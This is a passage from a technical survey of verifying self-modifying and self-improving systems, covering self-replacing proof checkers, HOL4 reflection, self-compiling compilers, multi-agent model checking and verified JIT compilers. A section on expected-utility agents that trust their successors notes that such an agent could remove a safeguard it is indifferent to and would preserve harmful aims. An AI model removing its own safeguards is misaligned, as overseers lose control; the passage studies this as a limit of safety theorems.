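Users switch checkers to shorten proofs. To get from "A or B" to "B or A", `logic.proofp` requires the instance "not A, or A" of one basic rule and then an application of another, called cut. The Level 2 checker does this in one step, and adds 25 other small logical rules. Proving the Level 2 fidelity claim with `logic.proofp` took 4,188 theorems, and the proofs occupy 1.7 GB, although about 80% of the definitions and theorems are general groundwork. Users then prove the Level 3 fidelity claim with the Level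 2 checker, and so on up to Level 11, which can apply whole sequences of proof-search tactics as one step.

Davis and Myreen built a proof of the same theorem for different levels. The attempt at Level 1 failed after using more than 25 GB of memory. A selection of the other results shows how much the higher levels help:

| Checker | Proof size (million Lisp pairs) | Time to build (seconds) | Time to check (seconds) |
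|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 8,289 | 6,238 | 31,451 |
| Level 4 | 1,117 | 2,279 | 2,816 |
| Level 7 | 222 | 768 | 1,874 |
| Level 10 | 58 | 65 | 457 |
| Level 11 | 27 | 8 | 163 |

The full sequence of replacements involves 2,081 definitions and 13,563 theorems. It takes five days on Jitawa, a Lisp system that Davis and Myreen built and verified for the purpose, which is about eight times as long as on a leading conventional Lisp system.

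Löb's theorem doesn't block these replacements, because it restricts proofs of □φ → φ, whereas the fidelity claim has the form "if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then □φ". Every fidelity claim refers to `logic.proofp`, not to the most recent checker, so small deviations cannot accumulate from one replacement to the next. Each new checker is faster, but the logic never becomes stronger, so the checker cannot prove anything that was unprovable before.

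The scheme still depends on the logic proving only true statements about which proofs exist, and a consistent logic can prove false ones. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ordinary arithmetic is consistent, it remains consistent when the false axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" is added. But the resulting theory proves that it is inconsistent, and therefore that every formula has a proof in it. A prover based on this theory could prove the fidelity claim for a checker that accepts everything, and would then install that checker.

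To rule out such a failure, Davis and Myreen used HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic. They proved that Milawa's logic derives only true formulas, that the kernel follows the logic whichever checkers a user installs, and that Jitawa's 8,200 machine instructions run the kernel correctly. Together these results prove that, on any input, Milawa running on Jitawa either stops with an error message or reports only true formulas. Higher-order logic is strong enough to prove Milawa's logic sound, which Milawa's logic cannot do for itself. The assurance about all future replacements therefore comes from a stronger theory outside the system, as it does when people design a gate.

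Developing and verifying Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years. The verification exposed two minor bugs in a kernel that careful readers had already examined, though Davis and Myreen see no way to derive a falsehood from either. Their theorem still relies on HOL4, the accuracy of their processor model, the operating system, and a short unverified program that starts Jitawa.

### Reflection in HOL4

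*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the stronger principle, "if φ is provable, then φ", in HOL4. It distinguishes outer HOL, in which the user proves theorems, from inner HOL, a description of the same logic as data within outer HOL.

Fallenstein and Kumar argue from a proof in inner HOL to a truth in outer HOL. They start from an earlier theorem that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of its axioms. A model assigns sets to the logic's types and elements of those sets to its terms. They then construct a model that copies the meanings of outer HOL. Their program automatically proves that an inner expression, such as "the successor of x", denotes the copy of what the outer expression denotes. If inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and because the model is a faithful copy, φ is also true in outer HOL.

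HOL cannot prove its own consistency, so the construction needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that outer HOL has a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets for the model. They intend this to amount to assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, which is an infinite number so large that the sets below it satisfy all the usual axioms of set theory. Those axioms, if consistent, cannot prove that such a number exists.

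The model cannot contain the universe from which it is built, so the copy omits that universe and everything that depends on it. Inner HOL therefore can't use the large-cardinal assumption, which concerns the omitted part. If a system relies on this assumption to approve a successor that reasons in inner HOL, the successor lacks the assumption it would need to approve its own successor. This is the same problem as in the descending series of theories, with large cardinals in place of indices.

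To let a system replace itself repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented model polymorphism, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Roughly, a safety claim refers to a model at an unspecified level of the hierarchy, and a version at one level can use its larger model to justify a successor's proofs about a smaller one. The unspecified level serves much the same purpose as κ. Model polymorphism makes repeated approval possible with a mainstream proof assistant, but relying on the result requires accepting infinitely many assumptions of a kind that HOL4 cannot prove.

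### Agents that weigh probabilities

An agent that acts only on proofs must be certain of its conclusions, but most practical decisions rest on probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this with agents that maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. In the paper, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it would not prefer to modify that version, given the chance.

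Their agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT). Such an agent responds to each situation in the way it would have chosen to commit to before learning which situation it would face. In UDT 1.1, the agent uses a single calculation to choose a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. For every policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. Demski and colleagues assume that expected utility depends only on outward behaviour, so the two policies have the same expected utility and the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

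Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying. A single calculation fixes all the agent's responses in advance, which leaves no separate later decision for the agent to trust, and no realistic agent could carry out that calculation. The theorem therefore avoids the problem the Vingean principle was meant to capture.

UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time, is more realistic but can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It receives $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it treats the two choices as independent and thinks the other will be red with probability p, it expects to earn 10(1 − p) dollars by pressing green and 5p dollars by pressing red. It therefore presses red whenever p is above two thirds, although pressing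 green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

Demski and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that any policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good when judged one response at a time. Under this assumption, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. They call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because the agent's trust in its decisions comes directly from assuming they are good. A further attempt rests on an assumption about how well the agent expects its future choices to turn out. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes that assumption to allow an error of ε. The error in the final result is no larger, but the result still doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave itself unmodified.

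Even if their assumptions were realistic, these theorems would provide only limited assurance of safety. An agent that does not strictly prefer to modify itself may still be indifferent to doing so, and could then remove a safeguard that does not affect its expected utility. The theorems also apply to any utility function, so an agent with harmful aims would preserve those aims just as reliably.

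### Compilers that compile themselves

Compilers are a promising place to try verified self-improvement because programmers already use them to build better compilers, and correctness has an unusually clear definition. A compiler is correct if the output program behaves like the source program. Suppose someone proves a compiler correct for every source program. If it can compile the language it is written in, the proof also covers compiling its own source. The result is another correct compiler, and by induction so is every later generation.

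Löb's theorem doesn't block this argument, because the compilers never check proofs and people prove the one required theorem in advance, in a proof assistant that no generation of the compiler can alter. But few verified compilers can compile the language they are written in. CompCert compiles C but is written largely in Coq's language. CakeML, a verified compiler for a relative of ML, can compile itself.

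The induction guarantees that every generation is correct, but not that any generation is better than the last. The first round may produce a compiler that runs faster than the one that built it, but if the compiler is deterministic, every later round produces an identical copy. Let S be the compiler's source text, and let f be the function from source text to machine code that it computes. Compiling S produces f(S). This program behaves like S, so it also computes f, and when it compiles S it produces f(S) again.

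Further improvement requires either new source code, which needs a new proof, or a compiler that searches among many possible outputs. If such a compiler is faster, it can search further in the same time and build a better successor. The proof can cover this search only if the specification permits many outputs for the same source program, which creates a security problem. On a shared server, the compiler's choice among correct outputs for one customer's program could depend on another customer's confidential code and so reveal something about that code.

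Designers can close this leak by requiring each compiler to follow a single deterministic rule that ignores confidential data, but the time taken to compile a program could still reveal a secret. The simple definition of correctness covers neither leak, so even a compiler's specification needs more thought than it first appears to. It is still far easier to write than a specification for an agent with open-ended tasks, because the agent has no source program to match.

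The proof must also cover the machine code of the first compiler. In 1984 Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor whenever it compiles a certain program. When it compiles its own source, it adds the code for both tricks to the new compiler. Even if its programmers then delete this code from the source, each new generation of the compiler will still contain it. A proof that source code is correct offers no protection if a compiler like Thompson's compiles it.

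## Theorems on systems of many adapting agents

When several agents adapt at once, a verifier has to account for every combination of their states. If each of n agents can be in any of k local states, the system has up to kⁿ joint states, so ten agents with three local states each have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. If each agent can also switch between two rules, its local state must include its current rule, and the maximum rises to (3 × 2)¹⁰ = 60,466,176. In general, r rules per agent give up to (kr)ⁿ joint states.

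A learning agent usually has far more than two rules available. Ten bits of memory per agent can encode 1,024 rules, and the same ten agents then have up to 7.5 × 10³⁴ joint states, too many for any checker to enumerate. These figures are upper limits, because a system may be unable to reach many of the combinations.

### Ways to shrink the state space

If the agents are interchangeable, a checker can record how many are in each local state and ignore which ones they are. Ten agents with three local states then have 66 joint states, or 3,003 with two rules each. The printer lock with twenty agents shrinks from about 11.5 million reachable states to 41. Symmetry can reduce the number of states by at most a factor of n!, the number of ways to reorder n agents, which is about 3.6 million for ten. The ten agents with ten bits of memory still have about 2 × 10²⁸ states. Because the counts don't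 identify individual agents, they can't be used directly to show that a particular agent eventually gets the printer. Agents that run different programs also aren't interchangeable.

Abstraction merges states that differ only in details the modeller considers irrelevant. For a safety proof, the abstract model must allow every step that the real system allows, and it usually allows more. If the abstract model cannot reach a bad state, neither can the real system, but a violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm. The lock's model is an extreme abstraction that leaves out whatever the agents learn. It is enough to prove safety, but it cannot show that agents learn to take turns, because it also allows agents that never do.

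Some checkers keep every state but store sets of states compactly, for example as binary decision diagrams, which share the common parts of many states. The first model checkers handled a few thousand states, and Clarke, Grumberg and Long, in *Verification Tools for Finite-State Concurrent Systems*, describe a dramatic increase in that number within about ten years, due to better representations. However, *The size of BDDs and other data structures* proves that no data structure that allows a quick test of whether a state belongs to a set can represent the necessary sets in polynomial size for all models and formulas.

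Bounded search examines only behaviours up to a chosen length. It is good at finding short routes to an error, but a search limited to twenty steps would miss any error that appears only after an agent changes its rule a thousand rounds in.

No known method avoids the growth for every system, and complexity theory suggests that none will. Demri, Laroussinie and Schnoebelen (2005), in *A Parametric Analysis of the State-Explosion Problem in Model Checking*, consider systems of k components that synchronise on shared actions. Deciding whether such a system can reach a given state is PSPACE-complete. This means that the problem can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the system's description, and that every problem solvable in polynomial memory translates efficiently into this one.

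The hardness proof uses the components to simulate a Turing machine. Each tape square has a component that stores its symbol, and two more components store the position of the machine's head and its control state. Each shared action names a rule of the machine and a position on the tape, which determines whether each component changes. With k + 2 components, the system can simulate any machine that uses k squares, and it reaches a designated state exactly when the machine accepts. This hardness result describes the worst case, which the lock's short proof avoids.

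Demri and colleagues also asked whether the difficulty disappears when the number of components, k, is small. A checker that enumerates joint states takes time of about nᵏ, where n is the size of the components' descriptions. An algorithm taking time f(k) · n², for some function f, would scale much better. If ten agents' descriptions doubled in size, its running time would rise fourfold, compared with about a thousandfold for enumeration. Problems that can be solved in time f(k) times a fixed power of n form a class called FPT. Most researchers believe that FPT differs from a larger class called W[1]. If it does, reachability is not in FPT, and neither is the problem of deciding whether a condition can become true within a few steps, so limiting the depth of the search does not remove the difficulty.

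Demri and colleagues prove the corresponding result without any unproved assumption for the modal µ-calculus, a logic that can express that one player can force a win. They show that checking its formulas on k components is not in FPT.

### An unknown number of agents

The designers of a swarm or a marketplace often don't know how many agents will take part, so they need a proof that holds for every number of agents. Checking one size after another never finishes. *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (Apt and Kozen, 1986) shows that no algorithm can determine, for every family of finite-state systems, whether a property holds at all sizes.

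The reason is that a row of agents can simulate a Turing machine. Each agent remembers one tape symbol, and one agent at a time also holds the machine's control state. That agent rewrites its symbol and passes the control state to a neighbour, as the machine's rules require. If the machine halts, the agent sounds an alarm, and if the machine runs off the end of the row, the whole system stops. For any fixed number of agents the system is finite, so TLC could in principle check it. If the machine halts, it uses only a finite stretch of tape, so the alarm sounds in every sufficiently long row; if it never halts, the alarm sounds in no row. An algorithm that could decide whether rows of every length are free of alarms would therefore solve the halting problem.

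Many systems avoid this difficulty because they have a cutoff, a number of agents such that if the property holds at that size, it holds at every larger size. The lock has a cutoff of two. If two agents in a larger group held the lock together, we could delete all the other agents from that run. The remaining two agents' steps would still be legal, because an agent may take the lock only when nobody holds it, and deleting agents cannot create a holder. The same violation would therefore occur with two agents, so a check that passes with two agents rules it out for every larger group.

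*Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) identifies three classes of system, which differ in how agents interact with one another and with their environment, and gives cutoff procedures for each. A designer can't just guess a cutoff, because a check with three computers would have missed the error in the ring algorithm, which appears only with four or more. Adaptation can also invalidate a cutoff. An agent that ignores the lock once it sees a hundred others waiting behaves correctly in every group of up to a hundred, but the argument for a cutoff of two fails because deleting agents now changes what the others do.

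Verification can remain feasible for agents that adapt in simpler ways. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms*, agents change their opinions in response to others, and a single finite model represents swarms of every size. Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues extend this work in *Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* to systems that agents may join and leave at runtime.

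An unlimited number of identical agents can be easier to check than a few different ones. *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2018) examines a leader that shares one variable with any number of identical contributors. Deciding whether the leader can reach an unsafe state is NP-complete if all the programs are finite-state, so a computer can quickly check a proposed route to that state but may be slow to find one. The problem is PSPACE-complete for recursive programs.

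This is because contributors can copy each other. If one contributor can write a value, any number of others could have made the same moves and be waiting to write it too. Once a value has appeared, it is available whenever the leader needs it, so the checker only has to consider the order in which values first appear. A variable with D possible values has at most D first appearances, however many contributors there are. The argument requires reading and writing to be separate steps. If a contributor could check and change the variable in a single step, as an agent does when it takes the lock, another contributor copying it would find the variable already changed.

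### What a coalition can bring about

A property in TLA+ concerns what happens in every behaviour. For agents with aims of their own, a designer may also want to know what some of them could achieve together. In 2002 Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which expresses such questions. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. For example:

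⟨⟨2, 3⟩⟩ □ ¬print₁

Here □ means "always", not "provable", and the formula means that agents 2 and 3 can keep agent 1 from ever printing. It is true in any state where agent 2 holds the lock, because agent 2 can hold it forever.

Such a formula needs no model of how the other agents learn, since the strategy must work against every sequence of moves open to them. It also doesn't predict what any agent will do. In Albayaydh and Zhao's *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two language models took part in an auction whose rules make it best to bid one's true valuation whatever the others bid. One model did so in all of its 30 trials. The other did so in 3.3% of its trials, although its bids were usually close to its valuation.

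If every agent sees the whole state, an algorithm can decide any ATL formula on a finite model. Real agents usually see only part of the state (imperfect information) and may act on everything they have seen so far (perfect recall). A strategy must then choose the same action after any two histories that look the same to the agent. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman announced that combining imperfect information with perfect recall makes model checking undecidable, citing unpublished work by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gives a formal proof.

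For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea build a finite model with three agents. Agents 1 and 2 can keep a condition called "ok" true forever if and only if the machine never halts when started on a blank tape. A finite set of states cannot store an unlimited tape, so they encode the tape in the agents' possible histories. Agent 3's choices split the runs into branches. After a given number of steps, most branches represent either a tape cell or a separator between two cells.

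Agents 1 and 2 each observe a single yes-or-no fact, so they cannot tell certain neighbouring branches apart. Agent 1 cannot distinguish a cell from the separator on its right, and agent 2 cannot distinguish that separator from the next cell. Suppose the machine moves right. In the branch for the old cell, agent 1 must choose the action that names this move, because any other action leads to an error state where "ok" is false. Agent 1 therefore takes the same action in the separator's branch, where agent 2 must repeat the move. Agent 2 then also repeats it in the branch for the next cell, which receives the machine's head. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles. The agents can avoid the error state only by simulating the machine correctly, and they run out of safe actions exactly when it halts.

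The proof relies on each of the two agents observing something that the other cannot. *Decidability results for ATL∗ with imperfect information and perfect recall* (Berthon, Maubert and Murano, 2018) showed that model checking becomes decidable again in certain cases where observation is hierarchical, even for the more expressive logic ATL∗. Observation is hierarchical if the agents can be ranked so that each sees at least as much as the next. A central controller with subordinates might meet this condition, but independent agents with private information generally will not.

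Much other work restores decidability by giving the agents no memory. A finite model then has only finitely many strategies, so a checker can try them all, but agents without memory can't learn. Giving agents a fixed amount of memory also makes the problem decidable, because the modeller can include that memory in the state, but the number of joint states then grows.

### Where learning ends up

A designer who knows how agents learn may want to predict the outcome, such as whether the agents will settle into taking turns. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) proved in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that for some games no algorithm can answer every such question, even though the learning rule is simple and fully known.

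They study two players who choose among m actions, with a matrix A that gives the payoff for each pair of actions. A strategy x assigns a probability xᵢ to each action i. Both players start with the same strategy and have the same matrix, so a single x describes them both. Under the replicator dynamics, it changes continuously:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx)

The term (Ax)ᵢ is the payoff of action i against the current strategy, and xᵀAx is the average payoff. An action therefore gains probability while its payoff is above average. This is a no-regret rule, which means that in the long run a player's average payoff is at least as high as the best single action would have given.

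The construction has three steps:

1. Cardona and colleagues had already found a system of polynomial equations, of degree 58, whose solutions move on a 17-dimensional sphere and simulate a universal Turing machine. Each input corresponds to a starting point and each output to a region. The solution enters the region if and only if the machine halts with that output.
2. Andrade and colleagues extend these equations to the surrounding 18-dimensional space, in such a way that other solutions approach the sphere, and then shift the sphere until all its coordinates are positive.
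3. In that position the equations belong to a family called generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, which originated in population biology. An earlier theorem embeds any member of the family, without approximation, in the replicator dynamics of some matrix game.

The players' probabilities then simulate the machine's computation, so an algorithm that could always predict whether they will enter a given region would solve the halting problem.

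The game may need up to about 10¹⁷ actions, though Andrade and colleagues consider this upper bound loose. They also conclude that convergence to an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy, is undecidable in general because it is a special case of the reachability problem. That inference needs a further argument, since special cases of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in the proof represent a halted machine's output, not equilibria.

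Practical learning algorithms update in discrete steps. One example is multiplicative weights, the discrete counterpart of the replicator dynamics. Andrade and colleagues derive a bound on the gap between the two that grows exponentially with the number of steps. They could therefore show only that multiplicative weights, with a small enough step size, simulates machines whose outcome is settled within a fixed number of steps, and they left the unbounded case open. On a real computer, a learner that stores its probabilities with fixed precision has finitely many states, so its future is decidable in principle, but even a thousand 32-bit numbers have 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, too many to check one by one.

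Andrade and colleagues stress that particular games may remain predictable, and they name potential games among the better-understood cases. In a potential game, whenever a player gains by changing its action, a single quantity common to all players rises by the same amount, so a sequence of such changes can never return to its starting point.

Some facts about learning are easy to prove even in a game whose outcome is undecidable. If an action's probability xᵢ is zero, its rate of change under the replicator equation is also zero, so it stays zero. A designer who excludes a dangerous action at the start can therefore rely on it staying excluded, without knowing how the other probabilities will change.

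### What the refuted hypothesis changes

Some published limits on verification algorithms depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which turned out to be false. ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for n variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each an "or" of up to three variables or their negations. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH by releasing algorithms that solve 3-SAT in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)).

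The improvement is slight for formulas of practical size. If the hidden constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables falls from 1,000,000 to about 967,000. Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the method gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The consequences researchers drew from ETH may still be true, but ETH no longer supports them.

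Chini and colleagues had used ETH to argue that their algorithm for the leader and its contributors was almost as fast as possible in terms of L, the number of the leader's states, and D, the number of values. *Complexity of Liveness in Parameterized Systems* (2019) draws on the same hypothesis for the corresponding liveness problem. Both problems are still NP-complete for finite-state programs, since that classification never depended on ETH. Most of the results on many agents rest on weaker assumptions or on none:

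| Result | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| No general algorithm for an unknown number of agents, for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall, or for reachability under replicator dynamics | Nothing unproved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm for the µ-calculus on a product of components (EXPTIME-complete) | Nothing unproved |
| No polynomial-time algorithm for reachability on such a product (PSPACE-complete) | P ≠ PSPACE |
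| No polynomial-time algorithm for a leader with identical finite-state contributors (NP-complete) | P ≠ NP |
| No FPT algorithm for that problem if only L, or only D, is small | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Near-optimal running time in terms of L and D | ETH, now refuted |

Researchers are re-deriving the lost bounds from other assumptions. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) derives limits from the assumption in its title. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm decides all formulas of length L in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are consistent with it.

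Brunner and colleagues prove a general rule for transferring limits to other problems. Suppose a polynomial-time translation turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of another problem, of size N at most about s^b. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no algorithm then solves that problem in time 2^(N^(1/b−ε)). If b is 2, the exponent can be N^0.49, whereas ETH gave a constant times √N. For N = 10,000, N^0.49 is about 91 and √N is 100. The rule loses logarithmic factors in the exponent, so it would not recover the full bound of Chini and colleagues, which contains one.

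## Machine-checked proofs of programs that generate or change code

No general algorithm can decide whether a self-modifying program is safe, but people can still prove particular programs correct. Doing so requires a logic in which code can change. Hoare's rule for joining two triples fails if the first program overwrites the second, and most verification methods excluded this case by assuming that nothing writes to the memory that holds code. In 1991 R. Gerth proposed avoiding this assumption by treating all code as data. According to Myreen's *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Gerth verified a few small programs in a toy assembly language and questioned whether the approach would scale. In 2007 Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg presented a logic for real machine languages that drops the assumption, and they proved the logic sound in Coq.

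### Separation logic and the frame rule

Cai and colleagues used separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic for programs that share and alter memory. Its main addition is the separating conjunction. P ∗ Q means that memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, and that P is true of one part and Q of the other. The frame rule then lets a proof about a small part of memory carry over to a larger one:

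{P} S {Q} ⇒ {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}

Suppose S writes 6 to cell 100. The triple {cell 100 holds 5} S {cell 100 holds 6} describes only that cell, and by the frame rule, anything true of the other cells stays true. The rule would be unsound with an ordinary "and" in place of the separating conjunction ∗. If R is the assertion that cell b holds 5, and b is 100, then R is true before S runs and false afterwards. The separating conjunction excludes this case because the precondition P and R cannot both describe cell 100.

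The frame rule is sound only if a triple's precondition mentions every cell that its code changes. This requirement makes the logic suitable for self-modifying code. Let R describe the bytes of a program T that will run after S. If S writes elsewhere, the frame rule shows that R still holds after S runs, so T is still in memory when it is due to run. If S overwrites part of T, the triple for S must mention those bytes, and its postcondition describes their new values. Any proof about what runs after S has to start from the new values, so nobody can apply the old proof of T by mistake.

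In GCAP, the logic of Cai and colleagues, blocks of code can overlap, and a block can be in memory at one time and absent at another. Before the program starts executing at an address, the user must prove that one of the blocks for that address is in memory at that moment. Cai and colleagues certified many small programs for MIPS and 16-bit x86 processors, including some that generate code while they run, but no complete compiler. The proofs establish partial correctness, which means that a program's result is right if it finishes, but they do not show that it finishes. They also assume that the processor always executes what is currently in memory.

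### When the processor runs old instructions

That last assumption can fail because processors often execute instructions from an instruction cache, a small, fast store of copies. If a program overwrites an instruction in memory, the cache may still hold the old copy. Suppose address 500 holds the byte 90, which does nothing on an x86 processor, and the cache has a copy. The program writes 93 there, which swaps the registers `eax` and `ebx`, and then reaches address 500. A proof based only on the contents of memory would show that the registers are swapped, but a processor using the old copy would leave them unchanged.

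Myreen's 2010 work in HOL4 represents memory as one function, m, and the instruction cache as another, i. Instructions that read or write data use only m. When the processor fetches an instruction, it looks in i first and uses m only if i has no entry for the address. Before every instruction, the model allows the cache to drop any of its entries and reload any others from m. Some of these updates are impossible on a real cache, which is too small to hold all of memory, but a proof that covers every such update also covers the possible ones.

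The logic distinguishes two claims about a block of bytes d. The claim `data d` means that the bytes are in memory. The claim `code d` adds that the cache holds no outdated copy of them, so that they are safe to execute. Several rules connect the two:

- The text of a program is part of the state. The triple {P} c {Q} means the same as {P ∗ code c} ∅ {Q ∗ code c}, where ∅ is an empty program text. The processor still runs in the second triple, and executes whatever its program counter points to.
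- Code is also data. A postcondition may drop the claim that bytes are safe to execute, and a triple that requires only data also applies when the data is code.
- A jump to an address held in a register turns data into code:

```
{eax v ∗ pc p ∗ data d}   jmp eax   {eax v ∗ pc v ∗ code d}
```

`pc` is the program counter, which the logic treats like any other register. The jump changes `pc` from p to v, the value in `eax`, and empties the cache. A program that generates code can therefore write the code's bytes as data, then run them by jumping to them through a register.

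The x86 instruction set has no instruction solely for clearing the instruction cache. Intel's manual describes new code as safe to run after a jump to it or to some intermediate code, but doesn't make clear which kinds of jump are enough. To assume as little as possible, Myreen relies on just one kind of jump. The assumption that this jump works is part of the trusted base, as is the rest of the processor model, although Myreen and others had extensively tested the model's handling of individual instructions against real hardware.

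The cache could also break the frame rule. Let R be the claim that the cached copy of address 500 is out of date. An unrelated instruction can still make R false, because the cache may refresh itself just before that instruction runs. Myreen's solution relies on the fact that only a write to memory, never an automatic update, can make a cache entry out of date. The logic counts a claim as true in a state if it is true there or in an otherwise identical state that a cache update could have turned into this one. R therefore still counts as true after the refresh. Proofs can still rely on a cache entry being up to date. They can no longer rely on one being out of date, but a programmer has no reason to want that.

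### A compiler that runs what it writes

Myreen used this logic to verify a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates a program into machine code when someone runs it. Its input language has eight instructions that work on a stack of numbers, and a program is a short string of characters. The string `=6<4-j0sj0.` computes the greatest common divisor of the top two numbers on the stack. The table lists each instruction in this string with the x86 code that the compiler generates for it and the byte offset of that code.

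| Position | Instruction | Meaning | x86 code | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `jeq 6` | go to 6 if the top two numbers are equal | compare, conditional jump | 0 |
| 1 | `jlt 4` | go to 4 if the top number is the smaller | compare, conditional jump | 8 |
| 2 | `sub` | subtract the second number from the top one | `sub eax,[edi]` | 16 |
| 3 | `jump 0` | go to 0 | `jmp` | 18 |
| 4 | `swap` | exchange the top two numbers | `xchg [edi],eax` | 23 |
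| 5 | `jump 0` | go to 0 | `jmp` | 25 |
| 6 | `stop` | finish | `jmp edx` | 30 |

Starting with 6 and 4, the program subtracts to get 2 and 4, swaps them, subtracts again to get 2 and 2, and stops. x86 instructions vary in length, so the compiler has to calculate every jump distance. Myreen reports that the proof exposed off-by-one errors in these calculations early on.

The proof rests on a coupling invariant, `jit_inv`, which relates a state of the bytecode program to a state of the processor. It requires four things:

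- the top number is in the register `eax`, and the others are in memory from the address in `edi` onwards;
- enough memory is free for the stack to grow;
- the translated program is in memory from address a, as code and not merely as data;
- the program counter points to the translation of the current bytecode instruction.

In the example, when the program is about to execute `swap` with 2 and 4 on the stack, the invariant requires 2 in `eax`, 4 at the address in `edi`, and a + 23 in the program counter. After the exchange, it requires 4, 2 and a + 25 in the same places. Myreen proved that whenever the bytecode can step from state s to state t, the processor gets from a state satisfying `jit_inv s a` to one satisfying `jit_inv t a`. By induction, the machine code matches every complete run of the bytecode. A separate proof shows that the code generator puts the right bytes into memory.

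Together these give a theorem about every bytecode program, including those written after Myreen finished the proof. If the program reaches `stop` and there is enough space, the compiler also terminates and leaves the right numbers on the stack. The theorem does not cover programs that run forever, as the program in the table does when given 3 and 0, because it keeps subtracting 0 from 3. Nor does the theorem show that the bytecode does what its programmer intended. If the programmer had typed the wrong destination for a jump, the compiler would have translated the mistake faithfully.

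The first version of the compiler generates all the machine code before running any of it. A second version generates code only when the program needs it, and so modifies code that has already run. This version initially translates each branch into two instructions that load a bytecode position into a register and call the code generator. The first time the program takes that branch, the generator translates the code at the destination if necessary. It then overwrites the two instructions, which together occupy five bytes, with a five-byte direct jump.

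Different inputs now lead to different machine code. If the greatest-common-divisor program starts with two equal numbers, it goes straight from position 0 to `stop`, and the other branch at position 0 remains a call to the generator. The invariant handles this with a partial map from bytecode positions to the addresses of their translations. Each branch in memory must be either the original call or a direct jump to an address in the map. The proof for this version took 2,550 lines of HOL4 scripts, compared with 1,231 for the first. Myreen also reused about 8,200 lines from earlier work.

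The first version took 0.128 seconds to find the greatest common divisor of 2 and 200,000,000, about the same as a C program compiled by GCC with optimisation. The translation and the input language are both simple. A small unverified C program obtains executable memory and starts the compiler. The compiler was a precursor of Jitawa, the system that runs Milawa.

### Analysing self-modifying binaries automatically

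Proofs in this style need a new argument for each program, or at least for each compiler. Blazy, Laporte and Pichardie instead proved an automatic analyser correct. Their analyser, formalised in Coq and described in *Verified Abstract Interpretation Techniques for Disassembling Low-level Self-modifying Code*, extracts memory-safety properties from binary programs. They ran it on several of the self-modifying programs that Cai and colleagues had published as challenges.

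Abstract interpretation runs a program on descriptions of many values at once, such as "between 0 and 9", and combines the results until they cover every possible run. For self-modifying code, the descriptions must also cover the instructions. If the analyser establishes that an address holds one of two bytes, it has to follow both ways of decoding the instruction there. If it cannot rule out any of the 256 possible values, it must allow for very many instructions, and the result may be too vague to be useful. The analyser reconstructs the program's control-flow graph during this process. According to Vincent Laporte's thesis, *Vérification d'analyses statiques pour langages de bas niveau* (2015), the Coq proof of such an analyser establishes that the analyser's results characterise all possible executions of the program.

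The user therefore gets a guarantee for each binary without writing a new proof. But memory safety is a much weaker property than Myreen's, since a memory-safe program can still compute the wrong answer. Because of the halting problem, the analyser also cannot approve every safe program.

### Compilers that guess

Most practical JIT compilers do more than translate. They observe the program while it runs, guess that some pattern will continue, and generate faster code that is correct only if the guess is right. If the guess fails, they have to return to the original code in the middle of a calculation. Barrière, Blazy and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Speculation and Deoptimization in a JIT Compiler*, verified this mechanism in Coq. One of their examples is a function of x, y and z, here in a simplified form:

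```
Original:
           d := 1
    check: a := x * y
           if z is not 7, return a
           return (x * x) + (y * y) + d

Optimised:
           Anchor (check, with x, y, z and d = 1)
           c := y * y
           Assume z = 7 and x = 75 (if not, go back to check)
           return 5626 + c
```

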